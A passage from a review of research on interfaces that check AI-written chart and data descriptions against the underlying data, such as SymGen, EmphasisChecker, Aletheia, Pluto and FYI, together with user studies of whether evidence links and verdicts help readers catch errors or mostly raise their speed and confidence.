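A separate program then replaces each placeholder with the value in that cell, which gives "Visits fell from 120 thousand to 60 thousand". The reader can hover over either number to see its cell. If the same table produced the chart, the cell also identifies the mark.

The model never types the 60, so it can't turn it into 65. In MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, a news article about the system, Shen explains that such a value is a verbatim copy. But the guarantee covers only the copying:

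- The model can choose the wrong cell. With `visits_2021` in place of `visits_2020`, a sentence about 2020 would give 75 thousand, an exact copy of the wrong value.
- The words around the value can be false. "Visits peaked in 2023, at `visits_2023` thousand" produces the correct 110 and links it to the correct cell, but the peak was in 2019.
- The model can write a number without a placeholder, and nothing then protects it from misquotation.

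SymGen also allows calculations. The model can write the 12.5% shortfall as the difference between the 2019 and 2024 values divided by the 2019 value, and the program calculates the result. If the model mistakenly divides by the 2024 value, the program will follow that formula and return 14.3%, but the reader can still see from the placeholders which values went into the calculation.

Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games and found that 99.77% pointed to the right table cell with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. A simple program that searched the finished text for each value in the table and linked every match was right only 35% to 46% of the time. The same number can occur many times in a table of basketball statistics, so a matching value often isn't enough to identify the cell. At GPT-4's accuracy, a text with 30 references would have about a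 13% chance of containing at least one wrong reference, if errors were independent.

The method can reduce the quality of the text when the model is weak. In a test with 32 finance questions and no worked examples, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% with placeholders. For GPT-4 it fell only from 94% to 88%, or to 91% when the model wrote an ordinary answer first and then inserted the placeholders. Writing the ordinary answer first requires the model to generate roughly twice as much text.

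### Faster checking, but no more errors found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether the links help people check a text. They took five correct basketball summaries and made three faulty versions of each by replacing one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. Sixty people each checked four summaries against the game's statistics, two with hover links and two without. Each summary was equally likely to be correct or faulty, and participants earned a bonus for right answers.

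With links, people took 20% less time on average to decide whether a summary contained an error, but they were no better at detecting one. They also felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. In the exit survey, 83% agreed that the links made checking easier. Saving time without losing accuracy is useful for anyone who checks many texts, but the added confidence is less welcome because accuracy did not improve.

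The result is surprising because the links contained the evidence needed to find the errors. Every planted error was a reference to the wrong cell, so hovering over the number showed that it came from somewhere other than the sentence implied. Some participants may have taken a link as a sign that the number was right, though the study can't confirm this. In the MIT EECS article, Shen suggests that readers can concentrate on the parts they need to worry about more, and the article explains that unhighlighted text needs more attention. In this study, that advice would have led readers away from the errors, which were all in highlighted numbers. The study included no errors in the surrounding words, such as "rose" for "fell", so it can't show whether links help with those.

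### What a link proves

A link shows readers where to look, but not whether the statement is true, because a false statement can be linked to the correct marks. For example, "They peaked in 2023" refers to the 2023 point, and a system that highlights that point has interpreted the sentence correctly even if the peak was in another year.

The usual way of highlighting makes this error harder to see, because fading everything except the 2023 point also fades the higher 2019 point that disproves the claim. Suri and colleagues require the highlighted marks to include all the evidence needed to justify a statement. For a claim about a maximum, that means the whole series, since any point could be higher. An interface could keep all six points visible and give the 2023 point a stronger colour.

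A wrong link can make a true statement look false or a false one look true. If the system links "their 2019 level" to the 2020 figure, the reader sees visits rise from 60 to 105 thousand and may reject the true statement that they ended 12.5% below their 2019 level. If it links "peaked in 2023" only to the years since 2020, the highlighted points seem to confirm the claim even though it is false. Readers are more likely to notice such mistakes if the interface also names the rows or period it has chosen.

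Displayed values need the same care. Suppose a model misreads the 2024 value as 112 and links its false claim of a rise to the last two points. Highlighting those points on the original chart can expose the error, because the chart still shows a fall. Labeling the 2024 point with the model's reading, 112, would hide it.

Statements about a whole trend are easy to link but may remain hard to check. A claim that a daily share price "fluctuated but nevertheless increased" over ten years links to the entire line. The highlight can show which line and period the claim covers, which helps on a crowded chart, but the reader still has to decide whether the description fits.

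An unsupported statement may have no marks to link to. In "Longer opening hours drove the recovery", only "the recovery" can be linked. If the interface underlines the whole sentence and highlights the rise since 2020, the chart may appear to support the claimed cause too. Linking only "the recovery" would be more accurate. However, a missing link is only a weak warning, because automatic systems also miss references to data in the chart. Readers can't tell an unsupported claim from a failed match unless the interface marks the difference, as EmphasisChecker is meant to do by underlining phrases that match nothing in the data.

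## How do interfaces check one statement at a time?

Some interfaces go beyond linked highlighting and test each statement against the underlying data. They work in three stages:

1. **Detection.** A program finds the statements that it can check. "They peaked in 2023" makes a claim about a column of numbers, while "Longer opening hours drove the recovery" makes a claim about something the data do not contain.
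2. **Testing.** The program works out which data the statement refers to, calculates the correct answer and compares the two. For the claim about the peak, it looks up the highest value and finds it in 2019.
3. **Judgment.** A person looks at the result and decides whether to keep, correct or delete the statement.

The process includes a person partly because the first two stages can go wrong. If the program tests a statement against the wrong years, someone who knows what the author meant can notice the mistake.

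Researchers have designed few interfaces for checking individual statements. Lan and colleagues sort the design techniques in 98 papers into five tasks: explaining data, emphasising parts of it, coupling text with charts, adapting both to an audience or medium, and verifying the text. They list 53 papers under explaining, 58 under emphasis and only 11 under verification, which they call "almost entirely unexplored". The systems in those 11 papers let people edit or correct the text, which is a weak form of checking because an edit box gives no evidence of what needs correcting. The counts slightly understate the work on checking, since they classify one tool's underlining of factual errors as emphasis and their search ended in August 2025.

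### Comparing the stated direction with the data

That tool is EmphasisChecker. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *EMPHASISCHECKER*, modelled it on spelling checkers. An author loads the data for a chart with a single line, writes a caption and presses a key to check it. The tool then takes five steps:

1. It finds expressions of time and uses the words around them to tell where a period starts or ends. "Since 2020" gives a start and "until 2024" an end.
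2. It finds words for rises, falls, highs and lows, such as "soar", "dwindle" and "peak". It starts from a fixed list and adds words that a small language model treats as similar in meaning.
3. It pairs each time expression with the closest of these words in the sentence's grammar. "Peaked in 1981 and then declined sharply until 1987" gives two pairs.
4. It matches each pair to points in the data. For a rise, it takes the lowest value among the possible starting points and the highest among the possible end points. If the caption describes a rise but the data fall between those points, or the reverse, the tool underlines the phrase in red.
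5. It compares the matched points with the five most prominent features of the chart. If they match none of the five, it underlines the phrase in blue.

In the paper's example, an author writes that house prices "declined since 1984" when she means 1894. A red line exposes the typo. After she corrects it, the line turns blue, because the decline is real but does not stand out in the chart.

A blue line therefore marks a mismatch in emphasis between the text and the chart, and does not show whether the statement is true. Earlier studies found that readers tend to remember what stands out in a chart, even when the caption describes something else. Kim and colleagues examined 250 charts with text by professional authors and found that text and chart emphasised different things in 35% of them.

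To measure prominence, the tool draws a straight line from the first point to the last and finds the point farthest from it. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the tool keeps the point, splits the line there and repeats the procedure on both parts. It runs the whole procedure with thresholds from 0 to 0.25 of the chart's diagonal, and a point's score is the highest threshold at which the tool keeps it. On the library chart, at the 500 by 240 pixels assumed earlier, the 2020 low scores 0.20 and the 2023 high only 0.05.

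### What the direction rule catches and misses

The table applies the red-underline rule to five false statements about the library. The second and third come from the original description.

| False statement | Values the rule compares (thousands) | Red underline? |
|---|---|---|
| Visits rose between 2023 and 2024 | 110 and 105 | Yes, because visits fell |
| They then rose every year to 2024 | 60 and 105 | No |
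| They peaked in 2023 | None, because the rule tests only trends | No |
| Between 2019 and 2020, visits fell to 65,000 | 120 and 60 | No, because it ignores the stated number |
| Visits plummeted between 2023 and 2024 | 110 and 105 | No, because it ignores the size of the fall |

The second statement gives only an end date, so the tool uses the year with the lowest earlier value as the start. That is 2020, with a value of 60, which happens to be the start the author meant. Visits did rise between those two years, but the tool doesn't check "every year". The rise since 2020 is also one of the chart's most prominent features, so the tool would colour it green to show that the caption matches it. An author could easily read this as approval of a false sentence.

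The 2023 high probably falls just outside the top five features, so "They peaked in 2023" would get a blue line. The line might prompt the author to reread the sentence, but for a reason unrelated to the error.

The fourth step also makes a caption more likely to pass the check. Suppose the library published monthly figures and an author wrote that visits fell from 2022 to 2023. The tool would compare the busiest month of 2022 with the quietest month of 2023. If those months had 10,000 and 7,000 visits, the tool would find a fall, even if the yearly total rose from 90,000 to 110,000.

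Even a perfect direction check would miss most errors, because wrong directions accounted for about a third of the false statements that Wang and colleagues found in the first ChartInsighter test.

### How EmphasisChecker performed

Kim and colleagues tested how well the tool finds the data a caption refers to, but not how many false statements it catches. It found all the references correctly in 57 of 81 sentences (70%). In 22 sentences it missed at least one reference, and in four it reported one that did not exist. It often fails when a sentence depends on the one before, because it processes each sentence separately.

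Twelve people who regularly write about charts then used both the tool and a plain editor without the checks. All 12 found EmphasisChecker more useful. They rated its guidance 4.33 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the plain editor. The difference in ease of use was not statistically significant.

The version participants used was less accurate, correct on 56% of sentences. Ten participants ran into its mistakes, and all ten noticed them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to authors knowing what they meant to write. Readers of someone else's text don't have that advantage. Three participants reworded captions just so that the tool would interpret them correctly.

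Two participants also dismissed correct results. One typed 2018 instead of 2008, a year the chart did not cover, and took the missing match for a fault in the tool. The other typed 1987 instead of 1997 and ignored the wrong period that the tool displayed. These two cases are anecdotal, but they suggest that a checker's own errors can lead readers to dismiss its correct warnings.

### Translating a claim into a calculation

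Aletheia, the system in *The Data Says Otherwise* (2024), handles more kinds of claim. It checks articles against a dataset that the user supplies, so it works on tables of data and doesn't need a chart. "They peaked in 2023" would go through these steps:

1. GPT-4 finds the data claims in the text and works out that "They" means library visits.
2. It assigns the claim to one of ten types, in this case an extreme. The other types are value, rank, proportion, difference, trend, association, categorisation, distribution and outlier.
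3. It fills in a structured record. The measure is visits, the claimed value is the maximum, the focus is 2023, and there are no filters.
4. An ordinary program retrieves the data, finds that the maximum was in 2019 and marks the claim as inaccurate.
5. The interface colours the claim by its verdict: accurate, inaccurate or unverifiable. Clicking on it opens the evidence, which the user can view as a table or a chart.

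The language model never decides whether the claim is true, but the verdict depends on the record it writes. If it added the filter "2020 onwards", the maximum would be 110, the value for 2023, and the program would mark the claim as accurate. The interface therefore shows the filters as labels the user can edit, and it retests the claim after each edit. Aletheia can also suggest corrections, such as changing a basketball player's rank from fourth to eighth in the paper's example.

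For a trend, Aletheia's program compares only the first and last values of the period, so, like EmphasisChecker, it can miss a dip within the period. It would mark "They then rose every year to 2024" as accurate. A user could still see the dip at the end by opening the chart, but would have little reason to look after seeing the sentence marked accurate.

The researchers tested the second and third steps on 400 claims, 40 of each type, which they generated from templates and had GPT paraphrase. GPT-4 identified the type of every claim, and its record was completely right for 89.5% of them, but for only 45% of the claims about proportions. One proportion claim was that 75.59% of the 2013 budget for Italian films went to films with a rating above 6. The year and country define the whole and the rating defines the part, so a model that confuses them will calculate a share of the wrong total.

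The 89.5% measures only translation accuracy, on tidy, single claims for which the right dataset was already known. Claims in real articles can combine several facts or use vaguer words, and the paper doesn't report how often Aletheia's final verdicts on such articles are right.

### Tables or charts as evidence

The same paper compares tables with charts as evidence. Twenty graduate students judged claims, half of them accurate, covering 13 kinds of fact. They read a claim, saw the system's verdict and then opened the evidence, which was a table for one group and a chart for the other. In a second round, the groups switched formats and said which they preferred.

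| Measure | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per claim, first round | 15.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Average confidence shift (−2 favours tables, 2 favours charts) | | 0.56 |
| Average preference (same scale) | | 0.81 |

Compared with tables, charts roughly halved the time participants took, without a significant change in accuracy. Charts helped most with patterns across many points. For claims about trends, the average confidence shift was 1.33. For claims that two quantities vary together, 88% of judgments made with charts were correct, compared with 68% with tables. The table group did better on outliers (72.5% against 60%), perhaps because people disagree about how far a point must lie from the rest to count as one. Participants slightly preferred tables for sums and proportions, where a single number is enough to check the claim.

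All participants saw a verdict before the evidence, so the 90% accuracy doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. They were also used to working with data, so other readers might find the charts harder.

Nineteen of the 20 participants felt more confident when they could see the filters, which makes sense because a wrong filter can reverse a verdict. Fifteen said they would be less confident if the display showed only a summary figure without the individual values behind it. Yet all of them agreed that they hadn't examined those values closely, so showing raw data can raise confidence even if nobody examines them closely.

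### Checking while writing

Srinivasan, Setlur and Satyanarayan (2025), in *Pluto*, built the check into a tool for writing text and designing charts together. GPT-4 can draft a description, finish a sentence or write a note about the bars the writer has selected. Pluto also suggests changes to the chart based on the text. If a description begins with the most expensive type of home, for example, it suggests sorting the bars by price.

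When the author clicks "Suggest", Pluto sorts the statements by the four levels of content described earlier, using a classifier trained on Lundgard and Satyanarayan's corpus. It extracts the data items and the pattern each statement mentions, then looks for that pattern in the data. If it can't confirm the pattern, it puts a dashed border around the statement. The author can hover over the statement to highlight the marks it refers to, then edit the statement or click "Confirm".

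In one example, a generated description mentions a "significant fluctuation" in film earnings. Pluto flags the sentence because it can't confirm that the fluctuation is significant, and the author removes the adjective. EmphasisChecker would have no basis for flagging that word.

Ten employees of a data analytics company used Pluto to write about three charts, and seven of them usually began with a generated description. Seven participants said they valued the flags, and one said that people are lazy and the extra step would save them embarrassment. One participant didn't want flags on text written by hand, and two wanted fewer flags. Based on this feedback, Srinivasan and colleagues recommend that future tools include ways to verify text against the chart. They didn't count the errors that participants caught or missed, so the study is better evidence that users want such features than that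 the features work.

### Newer tools and who starts the check

Most tools from 2026 that check generated claims work on data analyses or whole articles. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for records of what people click on a website. When a user enters claims and presses a button, an AI agent reanalyses the data with a fixed set of tools. The interface colours correct claims blue and incorrect ones red, and hovering over a claim opens the calculation behind it. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a browser extension that places such checks beside the article.

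The table compares five designs.

| Tool | Who starts the check | What the user sees | Treatment of claims it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmphasisChecker | The author | Underlines and the matched period | No mark |
| Aletheia | The author or editor | A verdict, the data and the filters | "Unverifiable" |
| Pluto | The author, when asking for suggestions | A flag and linked marks | The same flag as for possible errors, or no mark |
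| Law and colleagues' checker | The user | A verdict and the calculation | No separate label |
| ChartInsighter | The system, before it shows the text | Corrected text with links to the chart | No label |

If users have to start the check themselves, they may never do it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports only three attempts to verify data in 60 sessions in which novices made charts with conversational AI. Pluto partly avoids this problem because an author who clicks "Suggest" to get a title also receives any flags. ChartInsighter avoids it entirely by automatically rechecking suspected extremes and exaggerations, but it doesn't show users which sentences it flagged. For generated text, an automatic check with visible flags seems better, provided that false alarms are rare.

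### Evidence or a verdict

A verdict saves time, but it can hide an ambiguity in the claim. Law and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's statement that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchase between filling a cart and checking out. The hover panel shows that 67.3% of all visitors in the group filled a cart and 36% reached the checkout, and that the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all visitors in the group, while about 47% of those who had filled a cart left (31.3 ÷ 67.3). A blue "correct" label would confirm the subtraction, but it wouldn't alert a reader who took 31.3% to be a share of those who had filled a cart.

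In an experiment with 90 people by Law and colleagues, participants rated incorrect claims as less accurate when they could see this kind of evidence than when they saw program code or no explanation. The tool still relies on a language-model agent to decide whether the calculated value agrees with the claim. In Aletheia, a program makes that comparison for most types of fact.

Other systems show evidence without judging whether a statement is true. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a component that links each part of a generated article to the line of code or outside source behind it. The boxes that Goswami and colleagues draw around chart marks serve the same purpose. Such evidence suits careful editors, but it comes from the process that produced the claim, so if that process used the wrong column, the evidence will point to the wrong column too. *Vibe Visualizing* recommends a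 second view that the system derives separately from the source data, and warns that agreement between the two views shows that they are consistent but doesn't prove that they are correct.

### When a statement can't be checked

If EmphasisChecker leaves a sentence unmarked, the sentence may contain no claim about the data, or the tool may have failed to recognise one, as happened in 22 of the 81 test sentences. Pluto's dashed border is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the data contradict a statement or that the wording is too vague to test. Only Aletheia has separate verdicts for supported, contradicted and unsupported statements.

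The label "unverifiable" means only that the current dataset can't be used to check the claim. Aletheia lets the user attach another dataset to a single claim and has GPT score the dataset's suitability. For "Longer opening hours drove the recovery", an editor could add a table of opening hours. But none of the ten fact types covers causes. The closest is association, and a verdict of "accurate" on an association would not show that longer hours caused the recovery.

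Aletheia also can't check the conclusion a writer draws from a true statement. Its developers give the example of a claim that unemployment fell between April 2020 and March 2023, "indicating a strong job market". Unemployment did fall, but the period starts just after it had shot up during the pandemic. They suggest also showing the years before the chosen period. This would help with the true but misleading statement that library visits rose by 75% between 2020 and 2024, because the reader would see that there were 120,000 visits in 2019.

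## Do readers catch more errors when they can check against the chart?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether links, flags or verdicts help readers catch more false statements in AI-written chart descriptions. Such an experiment would plant errors in the descriptions and compare readers who can check them against the chart with readers who can't. Wang and colleagues expect ChartInsighter's hover links to help people spot hallucinations, but they did not measure whether the links do. In July 2026, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* still listed the value of evidence links for verification as a question for future user studies.

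The closest evidence comes from related tasks, mainly those involving data stories written by people, AI summaries of medical notes, and articles checked against a dataset. Links from the text to its source usually make checking faster, and in one of these tasks they greatly increased the number of errors people caught. But most people who were simply reading missed an error even when the interface could highlight the relevant part of the chart.

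### What readers do without help

Kim, Setlur and Agrawala (2021) studied what people take away from a line chart and its caption. According to the survey by Lan and colleagues, the caption described one of the chart's three most prominent features, described a less prominent one, or was absent. Captions influenced what people took away, but when a caption described a less prominent feature, readers tended to report whatever stood out in the chart instead. Someone who saw the library chart with the caption "Visits dipped in 2024" would probably still remember the fall in 2020.

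This habit gives some protection against a false caption about a minor detail, because the reader may not take it in, but that doesn't mean the reader has noticed the error. The captions in the study differed in emphasis, not accuracy, so the results don't show how often people notice when a caption contradicts the chart. Another study in the survey suggests they often won't. Ottley and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that readers given both text and a chart did not integrate the two well.

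People may fail to check even when they have doubts. In *Vibe Visualizing*, 20 novices used ChatGPT to make and interpret charts of a dataset about films or cars. In each of three sessions, they wrote down three to five insights. Eight expressed some scepticism about ChatGPT's output, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data, each by a different person. Two of those three people were among the sceptics. The attempts mostly consisted of asking ChatGPT for its equations or how it had aggregated the data, so the evidence came from the system they were trying to check. On five-point scales, participants rated their intention to verify the output at 2.93 and their confidence in it at 3.73.

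Some of the decisions they didn't check changed the chart's message. Two participants received almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's values in one and added them up in the other. The researchers also found problems in ChatGPT's interpretations of 33 of the 178 charts.

Even so, participants wrote down only 11 factually wrong insights. They must have recorded between 180 and 300 in total, so the error rate was roughly 4% to 6%. None of the 11 was copied from ChatGPT, and ten came from people misreading badly designed or cluttered charts. Checking ChatGPT's text would therefore not have prevented these errors.

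Scientists working on their own data checked much more. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten researchers who study cells in tissue images use Claude Science, Anthropic's AI workbench for scientific analysis, for about an hour each. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work. Hugie and colleagues rated how closely participants inspected results at 209 moments, and participants moved on without looking at an available result at only eight of them.

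The main obstacle was getting a suitable view. The agent returned static plots, and four participants opened their data in napari, an image viewer where they could zoom in and switch between tissue markers. One of them had asked the agent to check a segmentation, the outlines that mark each cell. The agent returned plots of suspicious cells and their counts, but the participant wanted to see the cells themselves, and got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

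These scientists knew their data and needed the results, while the novices worked on tasks the researchers had set. Either difference could explain why the scientists checked more. Hugie and colleagues counted inspections but not errors found, so we can't tell from their study how many mistakes the extra checking caught.

### Linking and the detection of errors

Zheng and Ma (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation*, ran the closest controlled test of linked highlighting on charts. They took three short data stories from *The New York Times* and Our World in Data, and planted one error in each:

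- In a story about COVID-19 in Brazil, they added a sentence saying that infections were falling, while the line chart showed them rising.
- In a story about causes of death, they cut off part of the axis so that obesity seemed much less deadly in comparison with smoking.
- In a story about carbon emissions, they turned the vertical axis upside down. China then had the tallest bar, although its emissions per person were the lowest on the chart.

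Each of the 222 participants read all three stories in one of three formats, with 74 people per format. The first group saw the text beside a static chart. The second saw the relevant sentences on the chart itself, as annotations with arrows to the marks. The third could hover over a sentence to highlight the marks it describes.

The researchers waited until participants had read all the stories before asking whether they had found any misinformation, and in which sentence. The study therefore measures what people notice while reading normally. Between 62% and 86% of participants missed the error, depending on the story and the format.

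Zheng and Ma report that linking raised awareness compared with the static format, but the statistical evidence is weak. The overall comparison of the three formats gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published p-value for linking against the static format is 0.033, but it appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test with the same correction for multiple comparisons would give about 0.066.

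The Brazil story is the most relevant to AI-written descriptions, because the chart was sound and the text contradicted it. Annotations significantly raised awareness of the error but linking did not, although more people fully noticed the error with linking than with the static format. This may be because an annotation puts the false sentence beside the line it misdescribes, while a link shows nothing until the reader hovers over the text, though the study did not examine how either format works. In the emissions story, highlighting could have made things worse, because it would draw attention to China's misleadingly tall bar without pointing to the axis.

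Zheng and Ma also asked participants who had missed an error why they had missed it. About 46% of the reasons they gave concerned inattention to the relevant part of the story, a problem that links might reduce. Another 16% concerned trusting the text too much. One participant had noticed that the text and chart disagreed but assumed the chart was a misprint. A link would not have helped this reader, who had already found the contradiction.

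*Traceable Text* (2024) reports a far larger effect for AI-written summaries of medical notes. Its interface shows the summary beside the note, and hovering over a claim highlights the passage it came from. Twenty participants, most recruited from a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained real hallucinations. To answer correctly, they had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. Each participant answered two questions with the highlighting and two without it. Together they got 5 of 40 right (12.5%) without the highlighting and 28 of 40 (70%) with it.

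The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Links probably helped more here than in Zheng and Ma's study for two reasons. Participants here had questions to answer, which gave them a reason to look at the source, while Zheng and Ma's participants were only reading. They could also read the correct information directly in the highlighted passage, whereas a reader has to compare a highlighted bar or line with an axis.

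However, links to the evidence may not help even readers who have a reason to check. In the SymGen study described earlier, people were looking for errors, but hover links did not help them find more. The false numbers matched the values in the linked table cells, so the text seemed consistent with its evidence.

Links may therefore help most when the highlighted evidence visibly contradicts the sentence. If so, readers of the library description should catch a false rise between 2023 and 2024 more easily than the false peak in 2023. An experiment could test this by planting both kinds of error in AI-written chart descriptions.

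Readers who find charts difficult may benefit most. Lallé and colleagues used an eye tracker to detect which sentence a person was reading and automatically highlighted the marks it referred to, so readers didn't have to hover. Readers with low chart literacy performed better with highlighting than without it, but there was no clear difference for those with high literacy. The study tested how well people understood the documents and did not plant errors in them. Highlighting might also help readers catch errors, because people who can't find or interpret the right marks are unlikely to notice that a sentence contradicts them.

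### Checking with four tools at once

The study behind *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* followed people as they chose claims, checked them and reached a verdict. FYI opens in a panel beside an online article. The reader uploads the dataset behind the article and either marks claims by hand or lets a language model find them. The reader then has four tools for each claim.

| Tool | What it does | Claims on which participants used it (of 156) | Verdicts for which they ranked it most helpful |
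|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Check | Writes and runs code to test the claim, then gives a verdict, its reasoning and a chart | 90 (58%) | 23% |
| AI Chat | Answers questions, and can search the web or analyse the data | 91 (58%) | 35% |
| Chart Builder | Lets the reader choose columns, filters and a chart type, without AI | 105 (67%) | 30% |
| Table Explorer | Lets the reader sort and filter the data, without AI | 45 (29%) | 12% |

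After investigating a claim, the reader labels it verified, misleading or unverifiable and rates their confidence in that label.

Twenty-two people, recruited through university mailing lists and research groups, spent 30 minutes using FYI on an article about the film industry. The researchers had written the article from a dataset of 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. The data supported three of them, two were misleading, and one could not be settled from the data. Participants did not get a list of these claims and had to decide what to check.

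They gave 133 verdicts, but many concerned other sentences in the article that the researchers had not labeled. The researchers could compare their own label, the participant's verdict and Auto Check's verdict in 79 cases.

| Researchers' label | Cases | Participants agreed | Auto Check agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 42 (93%) | 44 (98%) |
| Misleading | 29 | 15 (52%) | 12 (41%) |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 3 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
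| All | 79 | 60 (76%) | 56 (71%) |

The gap between people and Auto Check is four verdicts overall and three on the misleading claims. These differences are too small to show that people improved on the automatic check. Participants had also often seen Auto Check's verdict before giving their own, so the two columns aren't independent.

The difference in accuracy between true and misleading claims is much larger. Participants almost always accepted the true claims, but with all four tools available they recognised only about half of the misleading ones. Most of the wrong verdicts concerned a single claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The article inferred this from the fact that dramas have the highest average rating in the dataset. A bar chart of average ratings by genre confirms that fact and can make the inference look correct too.

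The percentages also leave out claims that participants never checked. If all 22 participants had judged all six planted claims, there would have been 132 verdicts to compare, not 79. The two misleading claims could have received 44 verdicts, but in the comparison participants labelled them misleading only 15 times, about a third of the possible total. The claim that the data could not settle received only five verdicts. A verification tool can't help with a sentence that the reader never selects, which is another reason to check generated text automatically.

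Participants often used charts to check the AI. They opened Chart Builder 55 times after Auto Check had finished. Nine people usually started with an AI tool and confirmed the result by hand, six did the reverse, and four ran both in parallel, though many switched between approaches during the session. One participant relied more on Chart Builder after Auto Check gave a wrong verdict.

A chart that readers build themselves can be better evidence than one supplied with a verdict, because the readers, not the system, choose the columns and filters. But building a chart takes skill. One participant avoided Chart Builder because it took too much mental effort, and the researchers observed that people in this position had to rely on AI tools they trusted less. Ready-made links are easier for such readers to use, which fits Lallé and colleagues' result.

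The 55 occasions show how people used charts, but we can't tell whether the charts made their verdicts more accurate, because everyone had all four tools and no comparison group judged the claims without charts or without AI. The researchers also wrote the claims so that no single tool would be enough for all of them, which makes the article harder to check than many real ones. But the participants were unusually well prepared, so ordinary readers might do worse. They rated their experience with data visualization at 5.7 out of 7, had a 20-minute introduction and knew that their task was to check facts. Auto Check ran on GPT-4.1, and a newer model would probably give better verdicts.

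### Speed and confidence

The evidence that interactive checking saves readers time is more consistent than the evidence that it helps them catch errors. In *Traceable Text*, links cut the average time to answer a question about a summary with hallucinations from 2.9 minutes to 1.8, and accuracy rose. SymGen's links and Aletheia's charts also saved time but did not significantly change accuracy.

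These studies compare ways of checking, all of which take more time than not checking. FYI's participants spent 24.3 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict including reading. At that pace, the five-sentence library description would take about 20 minutes to check. An editor might accept that for an important article, but hardly anyone reading a caption would. Hovering over a sentence takes seconds, so readers are more likely to use links in ordinary reading.

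Someone still has to check that the links are right. When medical experts reviewed 159 of the links GPT-4 made for *Traceable Text*, they judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. An expert typically took 10 to 25 minutes to check a summary of about 150 words and its links.

Readers' confidence does not reliably show whether they have caught the errors. In *Traceable Text*, people who had links gave far more correct answers to the questions about hallucinations, but their confidence did not differ significantly from that of people without links. Participants without links got these questions wrong seven times out of eight, apparently without much awareness of it. SymGen's links raised readers' confidence slightly, but their accuracy stayed the same.

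FYI's participants rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average. Their confidence was about the same for claims they called verified (6.6) or misleading (6.3), and dropped only for those they called unverifiable (4.8). Ten of the 22 said they became sure once several tools gave the same result. Comparing tools helps catch random mistakes, such as a wrong filter in one tool, but it offers little protection against the claim about dramas, because every tool that calculates average ratings will produce the same true statistic.

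### Whether checking makes readers more critical

A critical reader should trust false statements less without losing trust in true ones. Zheng and Ma's participants rated the credibility of the text and the chart after each story. The average rating for the text was 5.14 in the static format, 4.89 with linking and 4.77 with annotations, and both reductions were statistically significant. Only annotations significantly lowered the chart's rating. Linking lowered the text's rating, although Lan and colleagues describe the study in their survey as showing that linking enhances perceived credibility.

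Every story contained an error, so the lower credibility ratings are a good sign. But because the study included no accurate stories, the ratings can't show whether readers became more discerning or just more suspicious of everything. The change was also small, and average credibility stayed on the positive side of the scale in every format.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people, who rated the accuracy of statements from an analysis of visitors to an online shop. In the first, all the statements were correct, and participants who could see the steps and results behind each one rated them as more accurate than participants who saw no explanation did. The second experiment, described earlier, included incorrect statements, and the same kind of evidence lowered people's ratings of those statements.

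Calibrated trust requires this pattern, but both results could have other explanations. The increase for true claims comes from an experiment with no false ones, so it could reflect a general rise in trust. Law and colleagues modelled the second experiment on their fact-checking tool, which marks both an incorrect claim and the value that contradicts it in red. Participants may have responded to the red marking as much as to the evidence. In ordinary question answering, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers came with sources.

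Readers can also enjoy linked text without becoming more critical of it. In an online study with 360 participants, the largest of the linking studies discussed here, *Vizualink* (Ouaazki and Holzer, 2025) tested a feature that connects an article's text to an interactive graph. The feature improved the reading experience, which made people more willing to return, recommend the article and consider paying for access. Some participants liked the interactivity, but others said it could get in the way. The study measured experience and loyalty, not error detection. Its results give publishers a commercial reason to add links, but readers could also be less inclined to question an article they enjoy.

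Help with reading a chart may even lead people to explore it less themselves. *Enhancing Data Literacy On-demand* (2024) tested a language model that guides novices through complex charts. Users can ask it questions in words or draw on the chart to point to parts of it. In a study with 26 participants, the guide helped people interpret the charts, but they engaged less with the system and came away with fewer insights. The researchers suspect that some participants relied too much on the model, particularly those with less data literacy and motivation. Lallé and colleagues' highlighting worked best for readers like these. Highlighting only shows readers which marks to look at, while a guide that answers questions can also interpret the chart for them.

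## Do verdicts and warnings make readers more careful or more trusting?

An interface can help a reader check the sentence "They peaked in 2023" by showing evidence or by giving a judgment. The evidence could be the library's six yearly figures, with the highest in 2019. The judgment could be a red underline, a truth score or a model's explanation of why the sentence is right. Judgments are quicker to use, but a reader who accepts one without looking at the chart will also accept any mistake the verifier has made.

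Most experiments on verdicts use AI-written answers about documents or general knowledge, and none of those below uses a chart description. Several measure only how much people trust the system. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it, so the most useful studies also count the errors people caught.

### Retrieved passages and model explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, directly compared evidence with judgments. They asked 162 crowd workers to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, such as the location of the study or its main finding, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an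 explanation by a language model.

| Measure | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
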